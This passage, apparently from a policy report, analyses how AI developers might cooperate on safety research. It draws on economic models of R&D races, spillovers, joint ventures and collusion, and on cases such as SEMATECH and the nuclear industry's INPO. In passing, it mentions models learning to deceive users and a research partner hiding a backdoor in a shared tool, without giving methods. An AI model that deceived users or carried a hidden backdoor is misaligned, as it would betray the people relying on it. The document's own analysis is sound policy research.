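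In 2005 Silipo added joint ventures to the kind of step race that Fudenberg and colleagues had studied. Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues describe the set-up in *Public Subsidies and Cooperation in R&D Activities*. In each period the two firms can share the cost of research or work alone, and either can leave the venture at any time. A firm that finishes alone gets the monopoly profit, but if both finish together, they share the market.

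Whether two level firms keep working together near the finish depends on how hard they will compete once they are selling the product. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 and the firms have one step left. If they split up, each pays 20 to race and has an even chance of winning, for an expected profit of 30. If they stay together, each pays only 5 and they own the result jointly. Firms that then compete gently might earn 45 each, for a profit of 40, so they have a reason to stay. If they would compete fiercely and earn 10 each, their profit would be only 5, so they split up. Earlier in the race, the savings from working together can keep even fierce competitors in the venture.

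Cooperation also depends on the gap between firms. In Silipo's theory, firms never cooperate if one is more than a step ahead. If the gap is exactly one step, they cooperate only when racing would lose money and cooperation saves a lot.

Silipo tested the theory in 86 laboratory races. Pairs offered a high prize for a joint discovery made more joint discoveries, and were more likely to cooperate throughout, than pairs offered a low one. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, players who started level cooperated more at first than players who didn't, and partners stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. The pattern was less clear-cut than the theory predicted.

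This suggests that when AI developers are competing for a large final prize, a longer timeline would delay the end of a joint project but not prevent it. The prediction is weaker for sharing safety research than for joint work on the capability they are racing to reach.

### Who makes the first move

Partners that start from unequal positions have a further problem, because the leader has to share before it knows whether the follower will reciprocate. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, study two competitors who take turns sharing ideas, one starting with *k* ideas and the other with none. The leader must decide whether to share all *k*, after which each shares new ideas one at a time.

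Their formula shows how a large lead can prevent the exchange. Suppose each idea cuts production costs by 20 percent, each player finds a new idea on 90 percent of its turns, and being ahead accounts for 40 percent of the payoff. A leader that expects its partner to reciprocate would share a stock of three ideas but not of four. Once the leader has shared its ideas, the size of its original lead has no effect on later decisions.

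The laboratory results matched this closely. When the gap was below the threshold, 94.7 percent of leaders started an exchange, compared with 64.4 percent when it was above. Among people generally reluctant to share, only 37 percent started one when the gap was extreme. Once an exchange had begun, players' expectations about their partner predicted who would stop sharing, but the original gap did not.

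Ganglmair and Holcomb recommend pilot projects and phased disclosure, which reduce how much the first developer to share gives up. A developer with many safety methods could start by offering one. Developers that begin exchanging while they are nearly level avoid this initial sacrifice. The experiment doesn't show whether an exchange would continue if a gap opened later, because the players couldn't pull ahead while they kept sharing.

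### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also share discoveries to persuade the follower to stop racing. Stafford and Trager model such a bargain between two states. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. In return, the follower does no research. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on. The leader keeps its last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI, so the follower gives up any chance of finishing first.

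The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents harm everyone in this model, and both sides also suffer fewer of them because only one is trying out new designs.

In one worked case, research produces a discovery in 40 percent of periods and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one, so the finish is about 25 periods away. The bargain holds only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower only one behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three or more ahead no longer fears the follower enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

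The bargain in this case depends on high stakes. The winner gains 1 per period for ever and the loser loses 4. If the loser would lose only 1, the follower would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one, because it would have too little to fear from a race. In most of the earlier models, a large prize had the opposite effect, because it tempted both sides to cheat. Here it also makes the leader willing to give something up for certainty.

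When the finish is distant, the deal lasts longer, so the follower expects more technology from it. The follower also has less to gain from secret research, because it would have to fund that research for many periods and risk an accident that revealed it. The deal can therefore survive in some cases even if the leader cannot check on the follower.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race works less well when the finish is far off and ordinary discoveries come quickly. The gap then widens until the leader has no reason to keep paying, and the follower refuses the deal because it foresees this. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to rejoin the race. Offering safety research instead might work poorly for the same reason, because a follower that received only safety methods would fall steadily further behind in capability.

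Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had thought capable of building one within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Protection by allies also helped keep that number down, and some studies have linked civilian nuclear assistance to a greater likelihood of pursuing weapons.

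Between companies, this deal would combine sharing with an extreme form of coordinated delay, in which one company stops for good. The deal also involves sharing capabilities, and the model leaves out spending on safety, so it is better evidence that unequal rivals can reach a bargain than that they would exchange safety research.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but its example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A hazard rate of 1/12 per quarter gives an almost exactly even chance over two years, so this trigger corresponds to an expected timeline of about three years.

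The example trigger depends on how close the other project is to success, not on how far behind OpenAI is. In the step race, a firm two steps behind would lose nothing by keeping such a promise, because it would quit anyway. A firm level with its rival and four steps from the finish would give up an expected payoff of 4. The promise is therefore hardest to keep in a close race, which is also when keeping it would help most. If one of those level firms withdrew, the other would slow down and finish in four periods instead of two, leaving more time for precautions. That benefit could disappear if there were a third competitor or if OpenAI's assistance sped up the leader.

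In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower receives technology in return for its restraint. The charter offers OpenAI nothing in return, so OpenAI would need another reason to keep its promise, most plausibly that it feared an accident more than it valued winning. In the RAND model of two countries, being near the finish strengthens restraint under the same condition. The clause therefore fits the view that danger makes rivals more cooperative as the finish approaches. Silipo's partners faced no such danger and tended to separate as they neared the finish.

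The promise also depends on OpenAI's own judgment that a competitor is safety-conscious and likely to succeed soon, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to doubt both. The safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 is a much smaller commitment, because it doesn't require any of the three to stop competing.

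## Spillovers: when joint research produces more than separate research

OpenAI does safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three remain free to compete for customers. Economists have studied this mixture of joint research and competition since the 1980s. They found that firms that plan research together may do more of it or less than firms that plan separately, depending mainly on the spillover, which is how much each firm's research benefits the others.

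### Two firms whose research leaks

In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, then how much to produce. If firm 1 does *x*₁ units of research and firm 2 does *x*₂, firm 1's cost of making one unit of the product falls from *A* to

*A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂,

where β is the spillover. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the firms' total output. Doing *x* units of research costs γ*x*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

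The firms always compete on output. If they also choose their research separately, each does

(*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose it jointly, to maximise their combined profit, each does

(*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

With *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and γ = 4, the formulas give:

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Total output, separate | Total output, joint |
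|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 7.58 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 7.58 | 8.13 |

Joint planning cuts research by more than a third when the spillover is 0.2 and raises it by about 60 percent when the spillover is 0.8.

The two cases cross at 0.5 because firm 2's research affects firm 1 in two ways. Each extra unit lowers firm 1's cost by β, which helps firm 1. It also lowers firm 2's cost by 1, which hurts firm 1 because firm 2 then produces more. In this model, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect on firm 1 is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above 0.5, each firm's research helps the other on balance. A firm that decides alone ignores this benefit and does too little research, which joint planning corrects. When β is below 0.5, research is partly a way to take sales from the rival,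 and firms that plan together lose that motive.

Joint planning raises profit per firm in both cases, from 11.8 to 12.1 at the low spillover and from 13.2 to 13.6 at the high one. So a company's willingness to join a research agreement isn't evidence that the agreement will produce more research.

Even at the high spillover, the joint figure of 1.22 is about a third of the 3.78 that would be best for firms and customers together. Firms that also set their output jointly would do a little more research (1.41), but they would produce 6.27, less than in any of the cases above. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin see this as support for antitrust rules that allow joint research, though they warn that their example leaves out many important features of research.

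### Sharing results without planning together

Two firms can share all their results and still set their research budgets separately. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that under this arrangement, technology improves less and prices are higher than with no cooperation. Firms and customers usually gain the most when firms share results and also plan research together.

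The two formulas above can illustrate the result, although Kamien and colleagues used a different model. Suppose a fifth of each firm's research leaks to the other firm without an agreement, and all of it reaches the other firm under full sharing.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.14 | 1.36 | 11.8 |
| Joint planning, no extra sharing | 0.72 | 0.87 | 12.1 |
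| Full sharing, separate planning | 0.63 | 1.25 | 13.3 |
| Full sharing, joint planning | 1.43 | 2.86 | 14.3 |

In the third row, each firm knows that its rival will get everything it finds, so it does little more than half as much research as before. Sharing makes up for most of the lost research, so the firms' costs fall almost as far as before. The firms benefit because they also spend 70 percent less on research.

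AI developers that publish or exchange safety findings while setting their own budgets are closest to the third row. A norm of sharing could therefore lead them to spend much less on safety, with slightly worse results. A joint project with an agreed budget would avoid this, and it need not replace each company's own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that each reinforces the other. Joint research makes up 20 to 80 percent of the total and grows with the spillover.

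In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that research leaks more between partners than between firms with no agreement, and that the spillover, β, can reach 1 if partners run integrated laboratories. They also expect general, early-stage research to leak more than applied development. By that reasoning, joint planning should increase work on detecting deception in any model, but might reduce work on safeguards for one particular product.

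### Competition that cancels the gain

In *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, Katz (1986) found that industry-wide research agreements do the most good when firms compete only weakly in the product market. They also do more good when research leaks even without an agreement, when members can share most of what they learn, and when the work is basic research.

Competition matters because a developer gains when its own costs fall but loses when its rivals' costs fall too. Suppose an improvement is worth 10 to a developer that has it alone, and each rival that also gets it reduces that value by 4. The improvement is then worth 6 to the developer if one rival shares it and 2 if two do. If three rivals share it, every developer ends up 2 worse off, so none would want the research done, even for free. Most of the benefit would go to customers. If the developers sold in unrelated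 markets, the improvement would be worth 10 to each, however many shared it.

Companies that compete for customers on safety could face the same problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing companies that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so if they planned that investment together, they would have a reason to cut it. But the provider may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit without paying for it. The leading AI developers are in both positions, since they supply models to other companies and also sell their own products.

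Developers could therefore use joint planning of safety budgets to hold safety spending down. Katz considers a similar fear, that firms would use a joint venture to slow innovation, and thinks this would not be a problem as long as each member can still do its own research.

### What a rival can do with a safety finding

Economists have since tested predictions like these on real joint ventures. But Katz assumes that a rival's improvement never helps a firm. Safety research differs from cost-cutting research here, because a rival's safer model can prevent a scandal that would hurt every company.

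Suppose a developer finds a way to stop criminals from tricking models into helping them, and shares it with its rivals. No customers change supplier, and each rival that adopts the method makes a scandal less likely, which is worth 1 to the developer that shared it. In the example above, the finding would then be worth 11 with one rival and 13 with three, so extra rivals make sharing more attractive. A developer deciding alone would do too little of this research, and joint planning would increase it.

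Other safety findings also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance. Suppose a developer shares such a method and a rival uses it to take sales worth 4 from that developer, while the lower risk of scandal is still worth only 1. Sharing would leave the developer 3 worse off, so it would need something in return, such as a payment or an equally useful finding.

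A finding can also expose how a developer works. Explaining why a model learned to deceive its users may require describing the training that caused it, and rivals could copy or improve on that training. A developer might therefore be able to share a safety method without harm, but not the evidence for it.

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research by these risks and by the chance that a partner would deliberately cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool. They judged research on verification and common protocols easier to share than research on infrastructure or evaluations. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. It can often be limited to facts that both sides already know, whereas an evaluation looks for new ones. Their paper is about rival states, which have more to fear from each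 other than companies do, but companies that test each other's models face some of the same difficulty, because the tests are useful only if they turn up something new.

Their paper gives a historical example of sharing a safety method without sharing sensitive knowledge. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

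### Openness about safety and openness about everything else

Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thinks openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Outsiders could then contribute, and they might help more with safety than with capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its performance.

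He is much warier of openness about scientific ideas and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front late in the race. The leader may then be unable to pause. In one of his examples, a control method takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead could not. A close race also makes it harder for developers to accept a safety method that slows the system down.

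Sharing a safety finding that improves capability therefore has a downside for everyone, not just for the leader that shares it. The leader loses some of its lead, which is time it might have spent on precautions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* seems to suggest the opposite. In its model, if every developer published all its capability findings at once, no developer could get ahead, so none would gain from racing. Each developer would also take full account of the danger its research added, because its findings would advance everyone's systems. The three developers would put an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power into research, the same as under a common rule, instead of 50 percent.

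The two arguments are compatible, because Bostrom describes close rivals who can still win by a little, while in the model no developer has even a small lead. Any delay in publishing or any research kept private would restore some of the competition. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use what the developers published. Since real openness would almost certainly be partial, Bostrom's warning is more relevant for now.

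### How the timeline changes the cost of openness

Bostrom adds that the best policy may depend on how far off advanced AI is. If it is a long way off, anything a developer publishes today would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so the developer loses little by publishing.

Suppose rivals need a year, on average, to work out a method for themselves. If the expected timeline is also a year, there is a 50 percent chance that they would still lack the method when the race ended. The chance falls to 25 percent with an expected timeline of three years and 9 percent with ten. A longer timeline therefore makes a developer less likely to lose the final prize by sharing. It also gives rivals longer to earn money from the shared method, but only the part of the race before they would have found it themselves counts as a loss. That part averages six months with a one-year timeline and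 eleven months with a ten-year timeline.

This reasoning applies best to methods that rivals could rediscover, and less well to something like a large private set of test results, which a rival might never be able to reproduce. Bostrom also points out that a developer that can be open now and secret later avoids most of the disadvantages of openness, but its rivals have no assurance that it will share the benefits of advanced AI with them.

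### Waiting for somebody else to do the work

Joint research also needs time to produce results. If the expected timeline is one year, a two-year project has a 14 percent chance of finishing before the race ends. That chance rises to 51 percent if the expected timeline is three years and 82 percent if it is ten. Developers that expect a short race will reasonably prefer exchanging what they already know to starting new joint research.

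More time could also encourage developers to free-ride on each other's research. How much this matters depends on when the research becomes useful. Suppose either of two developers could produce a safety finding at a cost of 2 and would then publish it. In one case, the finding protects current products and saves each developer 3 a year until the race ends. In the other, it protects only against the system that ends the race, and is worth 3 to each developer if it is ready by then.

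Either developer would do the work if it were sure the other never would, but each would rather leave it to the other. If both hold out, as in Fearon's standoff over the terms of an agreement, the results are:

| Expected timeline | Protects current products: average wait | Chance it is ready before the finish | Protects only at the finish: average wait | Chance it is ready before the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
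| 1 year | 12 months | 50% | 1 year | 50% |
| 3 years | 5 months | 88% | 3 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 97% | 10 years | 50% |

When the finding protects current products, delay costs both developers money from the start. A longer timeline makes the finding worth more without making it more expensive, so one of them stops waiting sooner. But if the finding matters only at the end of the race, waiting does no harm unless the race ends in the meantime. A developer with ten years to go is in no hurry, and the extra years don't make the finding more likely to be ready.

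A longer timeline may therefore help research on today's attacks and accidents a lot, but help research on controlling far more capable systems much less. The standoff can be avoided if everyone expects one particular company to do the work, perhaps because it has built its reputation on safety. That company may as well start at once.

In a joint project, each developer would also pay 1 instead of 2 and could start immediately instead of waiting, which would leave each better off by 1 at every timeline in the table. A joint project can also make research possible that neither would do alone. If a finding that mattered only at the finish cost 4 instead of 2, neither developer would pay for it alone, since each would get back only 3, but both would gain if they split the cost.

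*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and large upfront costs probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. It suggests that compulsory insurance could help. If the government required developers to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, it would in effect be making them join a research venture that they all had to pay for.

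A joint project would also keep the developers' safety levels closer. Tan suggests that unequal investment in safety research could give the safer developer an extra reason to deploy first (the saviour premium).

### When cooperation speeds everybody up

Cooperation can also make the race more dangerous by making every participant faster. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model to show how. When two developers pool computing power, data and some design ideas, the AI each is developing becomes more valuable. This brings both closer to the value at which they would deploy, leaving less time for safety research. Expected damage rises unless somebody charges the developers for it.

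In the model, the chance that deployment is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − *e*^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety learning. Suppose λ is 0.3, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and the value of each developer's AI is growing by 40 percent a year. If a deal immediately raises that value by another 4 percent, both developers reach the point of deployment about five weeks sooner.

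| Years of safety research before deployment | Chance of catastrophe without the deal | Rise in expected damage from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.15 |

The lost weeks do less harm when the timeline is long, because most of the safety research gets done anyway. This is another way long timelines favour cooperation, even cooperation unrelated to safety.

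Kapelko proposes that an intermediary should arrange such deals and charge a fee equal to the added damage. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. The fee is

λ*e*^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ,

where *D* is the cost of a catastrophe, *k* is the factor by which the deal raises the developers' combined value, and μ is the rate at which that value was already growing. For the deals in the table, the formula charges roughly twice the added damage. It adds together the time saved by the two developers, although both save the same five weeks.

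The intermediary would spend the money on safety research. Kapelko argues that developers would join voluntarily because finding a suitable partner, negotiating terms and checking compliance themselves would cost them more than the fee. If they tried to avoid the fee by dealing directly with each other, the intermediary could exclude them from future deals.

Some of the research the scheme funds will improve capability as well as safety, and Kapelko derives a limit on how large that share can be. Above the limit, safety can't catch up before deployment, however many deals the intermediary arranges. The limit is higher when deployment is further off. If it were 50 percent at some expected timeline, it would be about 67 percent at twice that timeline, all else equal. In a stricter version of the calculation, a very large programme is counterproductive if any of its research improves capability,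 because the capability gains grow faster than the safety gains.

Kapelko warns about pooling computing power, data and designs. In this model, a safety finding that did not improve capability would not bring deployment closer, so the fee for sharing it would be zero. A method like reinforcement learning from human feedback would make the shared models more valuable, so developers that exchanged it should pay a fee, which should be highest when they expect to deploy soon.

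## What studies of research joint ventures found

In the spillover models, rivals gain most from joint research when their findings leak easily and their products compete only weakly. Economists have checked these predictions against hundreds of real ventures in Europe, the United States and Japan. The studies are useful evidence on which rivals cooperate, what happens to their research and when cooperation turns into collusion. But they offer almost no direct evidence on timelines, because the firms mostly sold products year after year instead of competing for one final prize, and none of the studies varied or measured how long firms expected a race to last.

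### Which firms form ventures

Hernán, Marín and Siotis (2003), in *An empirical evaluation of the determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation*, studied European ventures from 1986 to 1996 that had support from two public programmes, Eureka and the European Union's Framework Programmes. They used a logit model to estimate how each characteristic of a firm or its industry changed the odds that the firm would join. They found that large firms and firms that had joined before were more likely to join, as were firms in industries that were concentrated, did a lot of research or had high spillovers. Firms were less likely to join where patents protected inventions well.

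In the fullest supplementary regression, with about 54,000 observations, doubling a firm's size multiplied its odds of joining a research joint venture by about 1.5, and having taken part in an earlier Framework Programme venture multiplied them by about seven. Patents and concentration had no statistically significant effect in this regression, but spillovers still did. Firms were less likely to join when knowledge took longer to leak.

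Firms may learn how to cooperate from past ventures, or some firms may be more inclined to join ventures in the first place. Researchers can't fully separate these explanations with the data. If firms do learn from experience, AI developers that start with small exchanges while they have time should find larger ones easier later.

In *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2007) studied ventures that firms had registered with the US government in return for milder antitrust treatment. They found that American firms tended to choose partners of their own size and were more likely to form a venture when it saved on research costs. An earlier version, *Strategic Choice of Partners* (2000), covers 174 ventures from 1988 to 1994. There were 20,942 possible pairs among the firms in these ventures, of which 502 (2.4 percent) had a venture together.

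The size gap is the difference between two firms' assets as a fraction of the larger firm's assets, adjusted for the number of members. At the sample average, a rise of 0.1 in this gap cut the chance of a venture by about 1.1 percentage points, which is large compared with the average chance of 2.4 percent. Cost savings had a statistically significant but small effect in the earlier estimates, although the 2007 abstract calls them an important incentive. Belonging to other ventures made no clear difference, unlike in Europe.

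Röller and his co-authors extend the model by Kamien and colleagues to explain the size effect. A firm with lower costs sells more, so it gains more from each further cost reduction and does more research. If the firms research separately, the cost gap between them widens. A venture cuts both firms' costs equally, so the larger firm gives up the chance to widen its lead.

Suppose the larger firm's unit cost is 50, the smaller firm's is 60, and the price is 100 minus total output. A venture would cut both costs by 10. Working alone, the larger firm would cut its cost by 15 and the smaller firm by 5. These invented numbers give the following profits, before research costs:

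| | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research (costs 35 and 55) | 803 | 69 | 872 |
| Joint venture (costs 40 and 50) | 544 | 178 | 722 |

The smaller firm gains 108 from the venture and the larger firm loses 258, so no payment between them can make the venture worthwhile for both unless it also saves at least 150 in research costs.

A leading AI developer would have the same reason to refuse joint work that brought a much weaker rival's products closer to its own. But sharing a safety finding would not necessarily narrow that gap. Assets are also a poor measure of who leads a race, so the American data support the theory about leaders and followers only loosely.

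### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

In 1987, fourteen American chip makers that were losing ground to Japan formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve the methods and equipment for making chips. The US government paid about half of the consortium's annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent engineers to work at the consortium's site in Texas for between six months and two and a half years. The companies kept their own research programmes and continued to compete with each other.

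In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) set out two hypotheses about what a research consortium does. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members commit each other to pay for research whose results spread to rivals, and which each member would otherwise leave to others. Their total research spending should rise, by at most 1 percent of sales. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop repeating each other's experiments, so they can spend less and still learn as much.

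The raw figures for research spending as a share of sales already hint at sharing:

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other chip firms | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Newer firms that spent heavily on research could explain the jump among non-members. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, adjusting for the firm's age and industry-wide changes. Their data covered 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, depending on the method. A middle estimate of 1.4 percent implies a saving of about $300 million a year, which is more than SEMATECH's budget and about 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

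Lower spending does no harm if members learn as much as before. Members' profits rose relative to other firms', and Intel believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Productivity figures might have shown whether members learned as much, but they were too erratic to support a conclusion.

The $300 million estimate is shaky, and a fall in research spending is plausible but far from established. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis on the original data and found that the published article had swapped two sets of results. One estimated reduction shrank from 1.04 percentage points to 0.01. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. When they kept only comparable chip companies and gave larger firms more weight, membership still reduced research spending,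 by about 2 percent of sales in the long run. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data made the estimates less precise, and a method better suited to this kind of data showed no significant effect.

Flamm and Wang also dispute what a fall in research spending would prove. In the spillover models, firms that plan research jointly do less of it when spillovers are low, so a fall could result from either commitment or sharing. Sharing can also increase research. Suppose two companies must each spend 30 on the same preliminary work and then 20 on a product of their own that will earn 40. Alone, each would pay 50, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each pays 35 and both go ahead.

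The same difficulty would arise with a safety consortium. If a developer joined one and then cut its own safety budget, it might be avoiding wasteful duplication, or it might be doing less for safety. Observers could not tell which from its spending, and safety research has no output as easy to count as chips. Some duplication is also worth funding, because a second team may catch a fault that the first missed.

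Three members left SEMATECH in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had drifted from developing better manufacturing processes towards giving money to equipment makers. Executives at smaller firms outside it said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. These disputes were about the terms of cooperation, as Fearon would expect in a long-lasting arrangement. But after the government stopped paying in 1996, the remaining members contributed more than before, so they evidently thought the work worthwhile.

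### Many consortia in Japan

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, compared many research consortia. They identified nearly every research project between Japanese companies that began between 1980 and 1992 with some government involvement, and had usable data on about 145. They counted each member's patents in the technologies its consortium targeted, before, during and after the project. They compared members with similar firms that had not joined, and adjusted for each project's spending, since more money alone should produce more patents.

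Consortia did better when the potential for spillovers among their members was higher. They did worse when their members competed more in the product market, though this link was statistically weaker. Basic research produced the best results, but the ratings behind this finding covered only 53 consortia. All three findings match what Katz predicted in 1986.

The finding on rivalry matters most for AI developers but is also the hardest to apply to them. In the average consortium, a member shared about 17 percent of its product markets with each partner, and in the most competitive consortium the figure was 77 percent. The leading AI developers sell very similar products to many of the same customers, so their overlap is near the top of this range or above it. The Japanese government also subsidised the work, tried to bring together firms with complementary strengths, and pressed them to share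 all their results. Rivals that set up a consortium on their own might choose narrower topics and share less.

In an earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), the same two economists found that firms that often took part in consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Irwin and Klenow found the opposite for SEMATECH. *R&D Spillovers Through RJV Cooperation*, by Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues, reports lower research spending among venture partners with similar technologies. There seems to be no general answer to whether joint research adds to or replaces members' own work, and the spillover models allow for both.

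Banal-Estañol and his colleagues also found that competition from a rival hurt a firm less if the two were partners in a venture. This could be because the firm had access to the rival's findings, or because the two had a quiet understanding not to compete too hard.

### When research partners become a cartel

Research partners have good reasons to meet, and they can use the meetings to discuss prices. Companies keep price-fixing agreements secret, so economists have had to look for indirect evidence of them.

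Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used American market shares from 1985 to 1999 to look for collusion among members of research joint ventures. A venture that only lowers its members' costs should raise their combined market share, but if the members use it to restrict output and raise prices, their share will fall as some customers go elsewhere. Duso and colleagues therefore treated a falling share as a sign of collusion, after allowing for differences in research spending and in which firms choose to join. They found that collusion was more likely where direct competitors belonged to several ventures at once and so formed large networks.

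The leading AI developers already meet in an industry forum and through joint testing and safety projects, so they may be building a network of this kind. But the same test would be hard to run on them, because market shares in AI change quickly for many other reasons.

Goeree (who now publishes as Sovinsky) and Helland (2009), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, tested for collusion using a 1993 policy change in which the United States strengthened its leniency programme for cartel members that confess. The change made collusion riskier, because any partner might confess first, but it did not make research less useful. Firms that formed ventures purely for research should therefore have kept forming them at the same rate, as IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion* (2013) explains.

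Sovinsky reports that the probability of joining a venture fell by 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. A 2019 version of *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* reports an average fall of 30 percent.

The timing of the fall is hard to explain unless collusion played some part, and the largest fall was in the industries closest to AI. But these figures do not mean that a third of ventures were cartels. Some honest firms may have become nervous about any regular contact with competitors, and other changes in these industries around 1993 could have contributed.

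European evidence is more reassuring. Aguiar and Gagnepain studied projects that the European Union funded between 1998 and 2002. Available funding differed between industries for reasons unrelated to firms' performance, so they could separate the effect of joining from stronger firms' greater tendency to join. They estimate that taking part may have raised labour productivity by at least 44 percent, a surprisingly large effect. Profit margins hardly moved, whereas price fixing by the partners should have raised them.

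A longer timeline could also make collusion easier, since extra years can sustain an agreement to fix prices just as they can sustain an agreement to share research. Rivals can also collude over safety by agreeing not to outdo each other, as some car makers did with pollution controls. A safety exchange that grows stronger over time will therefore need monitoring.

### Deadlines inside a venture

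*The free-rider problem and the optimal duration of research joint ventures* (Miyagiwa and Sissoko, 2013) comes closest to studying a time horizon. Partners in a venture usually can't see how hard the others are working, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. The paper shows that the partners can solve this problem by setting the venture's end date in advance.

An invented example shows how a deadline can help. Suppose a member can spend 1 this year to raise the chance of a discovery by 20 percentage points, and the discovery is worth 10 to it. If the venture closes at the end of the year, the work is worth 2, more than its cost, so the member does it. If the venture continues and its partners are 80 percent likely to make the discovery later anyway, the work is worth only 0.4, so the member leaves it to them.

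In their model, the best length for a venture rises with the value of the innovation to each member and falls with the cost of the research per member. The second prediction is surprising because one might expect expensive projects to be harder and take longer. Data on Eureka ventures supported the model.

The partners choose this kind of deadline themselves, and when it passes they stop working together. Nobody chooses when the AI race will end, and somebody may take the final prize when it does, so the study is not evidence that a short AI timeline would make developers share more. Developers with ten years to go have little reason to hurry with research that matters only at the end of the race, but the study suggests that a joint project with its own closing date could give them one.

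A venture's rules would also have to suit the timeline. SEMATECH's members had to give two years' notice before leaving. If AI developers expected the race to last one year, it would have an 86 percent chance of ending before such a notice expired, so a member's threat to leave would put little pressure on the others.

### Nuclear operators and one another's accidents

The ventures above mostly developed products and ways of making them, whereas American nuclear operators have shared safety practices for more than four decades. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in a report by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety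 Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes how a commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for drilling companies.

Nuclear plants share operating practices and lessons from past problems, and lend each other staff. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* gives an example from 2006, when Entergy's River Bend plant had to cut power and shut down several times because of trouble controlling its reactor. One of its operators called a manager he had met on an industry committee. The manager worked for Exelon, a competitor, but he spent a week at River Bend with his superiors' full support, and the plant put his suggestions to good use over the following year.

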